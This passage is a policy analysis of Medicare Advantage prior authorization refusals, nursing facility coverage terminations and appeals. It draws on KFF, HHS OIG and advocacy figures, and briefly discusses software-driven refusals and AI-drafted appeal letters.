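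The same regulation protects hospital patients better than nursing home patients. A plan must get the agreement of the physician responsible for a patient before discharging her from a hospital, but not from a nursing home. If the plan authorized the hospital admission and she appeals on time, it also pays until noon on the day after she learns the appeal decision.

The stairs at home would not be enough for this woman to win her appeal. Acentra Health's *Webinar Questions and Answers* explains that its reviewers consider where a patient lives but ask whether she needs daily skilled nursing or therapy that only a nursing facility can safely provide. A therapist's note that she needs daily training to climb stairs safely might meet that test, but having nobody at home to help does not. She does not have to show that she will recover fully, because Medicare also covers skilled care that prevents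 decline.

### Winning more than once

A patient who wins an appeal can receive another termination notice within days. *Policymakers Must Address Premature Terminations of Coverage by Medicare Advantage Plans* (Lipschutz, 2026) reports Acentra's figures for May 2024 to April 2025. Medicare Advantage patients filed 93% of the nursing facility appeals Acentra handled, though they made up only about half of the Medicare population in its states. Repeats within the same stay accounted for 27% of the notices these patients received, and one patient received 12 notices.

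Acentra sided with patients in 48% of their appeals against Medicare Advantage plans and in 77% of repeat appeals, according to ACPA's *News to Note* (2026), a newsletter for physicians who advise hospitals on coverage. If these percentages describe the same group of appeals, patients won about 37% of first appeals. One would expect patients to do better in repeat appeals because they have already won once. But a plan that loses three-quarters of repeat appeals is probably not waiting for the patient's condition to change before sending another notice. Acentra's chief medical officer said the notices often came at regular intervals, such as weekly.

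Since January 2025, CMS has required that when a plan loses an appeal and tries again to end coverage of the patient's care, it must state what has changed in the patient's condition. Only patients who appeal again receive this explanation.

Lipschutz, who works for the Center for Medicare Advocacy, describes an 82-year-old Connecticut woman with multiple sclerosis and a broken leg. Her doctors expected her to need at least eight weeks of therapy, but her first notice came after seven days. She appealed six times, spending an estimated 20 hours a week on the appeals, and developed serious pressure wounds. She left after the last refusal. The wounds worsened, and surgeons amputated her leg. The case shows how much work appealing can be for a sick person, even when decisions take one day. It cannot show how often this happens or whether a longer stay would have saved her leg.

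The timing of nursing facility discharges also looks suspicious in traditional Medicare. ACPA points out that facilities most often discharge traditional Medicare patients on day 20, the last day before they start to owe a daily copayment.

### The 2026 deadlines and the first published figures

The seven-day limit comes from a rule that CMS issued in 2024. The rule covers Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and the individual plans sold on HealthCare.gov, though some deadlines differ between them, and it excludes prescription drugs. Medicare Advantage plans previously had 14 days to decide a standard request and already had a 72-hour limit for urgent ones. The rule also requires payers to give a specific reason for each refusal and to publish yearly figures on their websites.

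The first figures, for 2025, were due by March 31, 2026. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected them from the largest insurers:

| Market | Standard requests refused | Refusals reversed on appeal | Median time to answer a standard request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% | About 1 day |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 47% | About 1 day |
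| HealthCare.gov plans | 18% | 43% | About 1 day |

Insurers typically already answered much faster than the new seven-day limit, so the deadline can help only the patients with the longest waits. The figures don't show how many such patients there are, because insurers had to publish only averages and medians.

Insurers also did not have to publish the number of appeals, so an insurer that reports reversing 0% of them may have rejected every appeal or received none. KFF found some of the figures hard to locate, and in July CMS told insurers that a page that can't be reached through ordinary navigation does not count as public. CMS has proposed requiring insurers to publish the counts, including how many refusals stand after appeal. The proposal would not break the figures down by type of care, but CMS expects to require that breakdown from Medicare Advantage plans under a separate requirement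 starting in 2027. A bill in Congress would make those plans report how many requests they refused using technology such as AI.

An insurer with a low refusal rate may still refuse as much care as one with a high rate. In 2024 Elevance refused 4.2% of requests and UnitedHealth 12.8%, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). But Elevance received three requests per member and UnitedHealth one, so both refused about 13 requests for every 100 members. If an insurer stops requiring approval for routine care, its refusal rate will rise even if it refuses no more requests than before.

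### What happens to 1,000 refusals

In 2024, the latest year with national figures on the share of refusals appealed, Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million requests and fully or partly refused 4.1 million (7.7%). Patients and providers appealed 11.5% of these refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the decisions appealed.

Out of 1,000 refusals, 115 led to an appeal, and 93 of those appeals ended in a reversal. The other 907 refusals stood. Insurers had reviewed only 22 of those on appeal, and nobody had appealed the other 885. Nationally, that is about 3.6 million refusals without an appeal.

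The 67% reversal rate for 2025 covers only standard requests at six insurers, and KFF weighted it by enrollment, so it does not mean that appeals have become less successful.

The pattern varies a good deal with the type of care. The inspector general of the US health department studied prior authorization requests handled in June 2024 by 19 insurers, which together cover 86% of Medicare Advantage members. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers admission to skilled nursing facilities. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) also gives the rates for rehabilitation hospitals and for long-term hospitals, which treat patients with several serious conditions.

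| Per 1,000 refusals | Appeals | Reversals | Upheld on appeal | No appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All care, 2024 | 115 | 93 | 22 | 885 |
| Skilled nursing facility | 180 | 171 | 9 | 820 |
| Rehabilitation hospital | 310 | 133 | 177 | 690 |
| Long-term hospital | 360 | 130 | 230 | 640 |

The nursing facility figures are the most troubling. Awesome Capital's *Private Medicare Denies Long-Term and Rehab Care at Exceedingly High Rates* (2026), a repost of a MedPage Today article, reports about 13,500 refusals, 2,445 appeals and 2,313 reversals. It attributes the 95% reversal rate mostly to UnitedHealth, which received 42% of the appeals and reversed its refusal in 99.7% of them. But without UnitedHealth, the rate would still be about 91%.

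naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind nH Predict, handled half of all these requests. It refused 14%, compared with 11% when insurers decided for themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of its refusals on appeal. These were decisions about admitting patients, not about ending their stays, and the inspector general's figures do not show what part any software played.

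### Why the overturn rate is not an error rate

As in the nH Predict dispute, people who appeal may have stronger cases than those who don't, so the reversal rate is not an error rate for all refusals.

A reversal does not prove that the first reviewer made a mistake. The original request may have lacked a scan or a therapy note that arrived with the appeal, in which case the refusal was reasonable given the records available at the time. The second reviewer may also disagree with the first about the same evidence.

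Medicare Advantage insurers have their own reason to reverse refusals on appeal. If a plan upholds its refusal, the case goes automatically to independent review, and a loss there hurts the plan's star rating, Medicare's public quality score. Medicaid plans and HealthCare.gov plans face no automatic outside review, which may partly explain why they reverse fewer refusals.

Low reversal rates can also mislead. In 2025 plans sent Maximus, the independent reviewer, 2,682 refusals of long-term hospital care, and it approved the care in only two cases, according to ACPA. Plans had probably already conceded the strongest cases, since they reversed 36% of such refusals on appeal in the inspector general's study. Maximus may also apply a very strict standard. Neither rate shows how many of the original refusals were wrong.

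The share of all Medicare Advantage refusals that were wrong depends partly on how many of the unappealed ones were wrong. Suppose every reversal in 2024 corrected a real error and every refusal upheld on appeal was right. The overall error rate would then be 9% if none of the unappealed refusals was wrong, and 81% if they were wrong as often as the appealed ones. The published data cannot narrow that range because they do not measure errors among unappealed refusals.

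The random re-review that would help state regulators could also provide an estimate of *u*. If independent clinicians examined 400 unappealed refusals and found 80 wrong, the estimate would be 20%, give or take four percentage points. About 177 of every 1,000 refusals would be wrong and uncorrected, nearly twice as many as appeals now reverse. The reviewers should judge each case first on the file the plan had and then on the full medical record. The difference between the two results would show how many patients lose care because of missing paperwork, which needs a different remedy from poor judgment.

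In 2022 the inspector general reported on a sample of prior authorization requests refused during one week in June 2019, and found that 13% had met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below the 81% of appealed refusals that were overturned, but the same share of all refusals in 2024 would be more than half a million. The office now plans to review a sample of case files on care after a hospital stay.

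### Who appeals

In the national data, appeal rates differ widely among insurers. Members of CVS Health plans and their providers appealed 19.9% of refusals in 2024, compared with 1.6% at Kaiser, which runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group. The data are totals for each insurance contract, so they do not show whether patients who live alone or have dementia appeal less than others.

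Help from an institution probably explains part of the variation. A patient waiting for a place in a long-term hospital is usually already in another hospital, whose staff know how to appeal and want to free the bed. ACPA relays advice that hospitals ask these patients to sign a form letting the hospital file a formal appeal for them. Lipschutz cites a nursing home operator who helped residents appeal up to 12 times and won every time. A patient at home who needs a scan may have no help beyond the refusal letter.

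Appealing also takes time that patients may not have. In the inspector general's study, an initial refusal delayed post-hospital care by five to six days on average. Many members owe a daily charge while in the hospital, so going home with less help can be cheaper, even for someone who would win an appeal. Others may not understand the refusal they received. In KFF's research, a quarter of insured adults reported difficulty with specific terms their insurers use.

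Doctors may also be losing an informal way to contest refusals. They have often telephoned the plan's physician to argue for a patient, but ACPA reports that some payers are replacing these calls with "informational discussions" that cannot reverse a refusal. CMS has said its rules do not prohibit the older kind of call. A doctor who used to settle a case in a ten-minute call may now have to file an appeal or give up.

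### Appeals written by AI

Patients can also use services such as Fight Health Insurance and Counterforce Health, which use language models to draft an appeal from the refusal letter and the patient's details. This could help most with an ordinary first-level appeal, where the patient has to explain why the plan is wrong. It matters less when nursing home coverage is ending, because patients can start that appeal with a phone call and the plan has to prove that coverage should end.

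A language model that drafts appeal letters cannot fill in missing records, such as a therapy note nobody wrote, and it may invent a study or a symptom, so the patient or doctor has to check the letter against the chart. About four in five Medicare Advantage appeals already succeed, so a high success rate would not prove that the letters work. A fair test would offer the tool to a random half of patients with new refusals and compare how many in each half eventually get the care.

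The larger effect of these tools could be to increase the number of appeals. If people appealed half of all refusals, insurers would receive about 2 million appeals a year instead of roughly 470,000. Insurers could hire more reviewers or use software to answer the software-written letters. Using software would cost less, but appeals would lose much of their value, which comes from having another person look at the case.

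### Faster appeals or fewer wrong refusals

A quick appeal lets a patient add facts the first reviewer never saw, and it directs reviewers' time to disputed cases. It is hard to replace when a plan is about to stop paying for a patient's current stay in a facility. But it helps only people who appeal, and they still wait days for a decision.

In the hypothetical sample above, 270 of every 1,000 refusals are wrong, and appeals correct 93 of them. Suppose a campaign doubled the number of appeals by adding 115 people chosen at random from those who had not appealed. Only about 23 of them would have been wrongly refused. If insurers halved the number of wrong refusals in their first decisions, 135 people would avoid one, without any delay. By this rough comparison, halving the errors would help many more patients, though it is also much harder than mailing a clearer letter.

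Insurers could improve first decisions by having a second clinician check them. At 15 minutes each, checking all 52.8 million requests would take 13.2 million hours a year, or about 6,600 full-time clinicians, and would slow down millions of approvals that nobody disputes. Checking only the 4.1 million refusals would take about 500 clinicians. About 20 could check the nursing facility refusals for all 19 insurers in the inspector general's study. That is a small staff for a type of refusal that insurers reverse 95% of the time when people appeal.

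The experiments on diagnosis suggest that many clinicians would agree with the first refusal out of habit if they saw it, and a second check would then do little. The clinician doing the second check should decide before seeing the first result, and should be able to call the hospital for anything missing from the file.

Insurers dispute that the problem is still this large. Their trade groups told MedPage Today that the figures date from 2024, that plans have since dropped more than 15% of prior authorizations in Medicare Advantage, and that the cost and quality of nursing facilities vary widely. Those are fair reasons to keep some review. But ending prior authorization for care that plans nearly always approved would not make the remaining refusals more accurate.

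Insurers also have little financial reason to fix the errors themselves. Traditional Medicare pays an average of $16,000 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility. At that price, an insurer would save about $13 million on the 829 out of 1,000 refusals that stand, minus what it spends on other care for those patients. A reversed refusal costs it little more than approving the request would have. The inspector general recommended that CMS address whatever is going wrong in the first reviews, but CMS neither agreed nor disagreed.

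For patients whose coverage keeps ending, Lipschutz proposes requiring a plan that loses a fast appeal to wait at least 14 days before sending another notice, and then to prove that the patient's condition has changed significantly. At $400 a day, the wait could cost a plan up to $5,600 for a patient who recovers quickly. CMS could reduce that cost by letting the plan send the notice sooner if the treating physician agrees that the patient is ready to leave. CMS already requires the physician's agreement before a hospital discharge.
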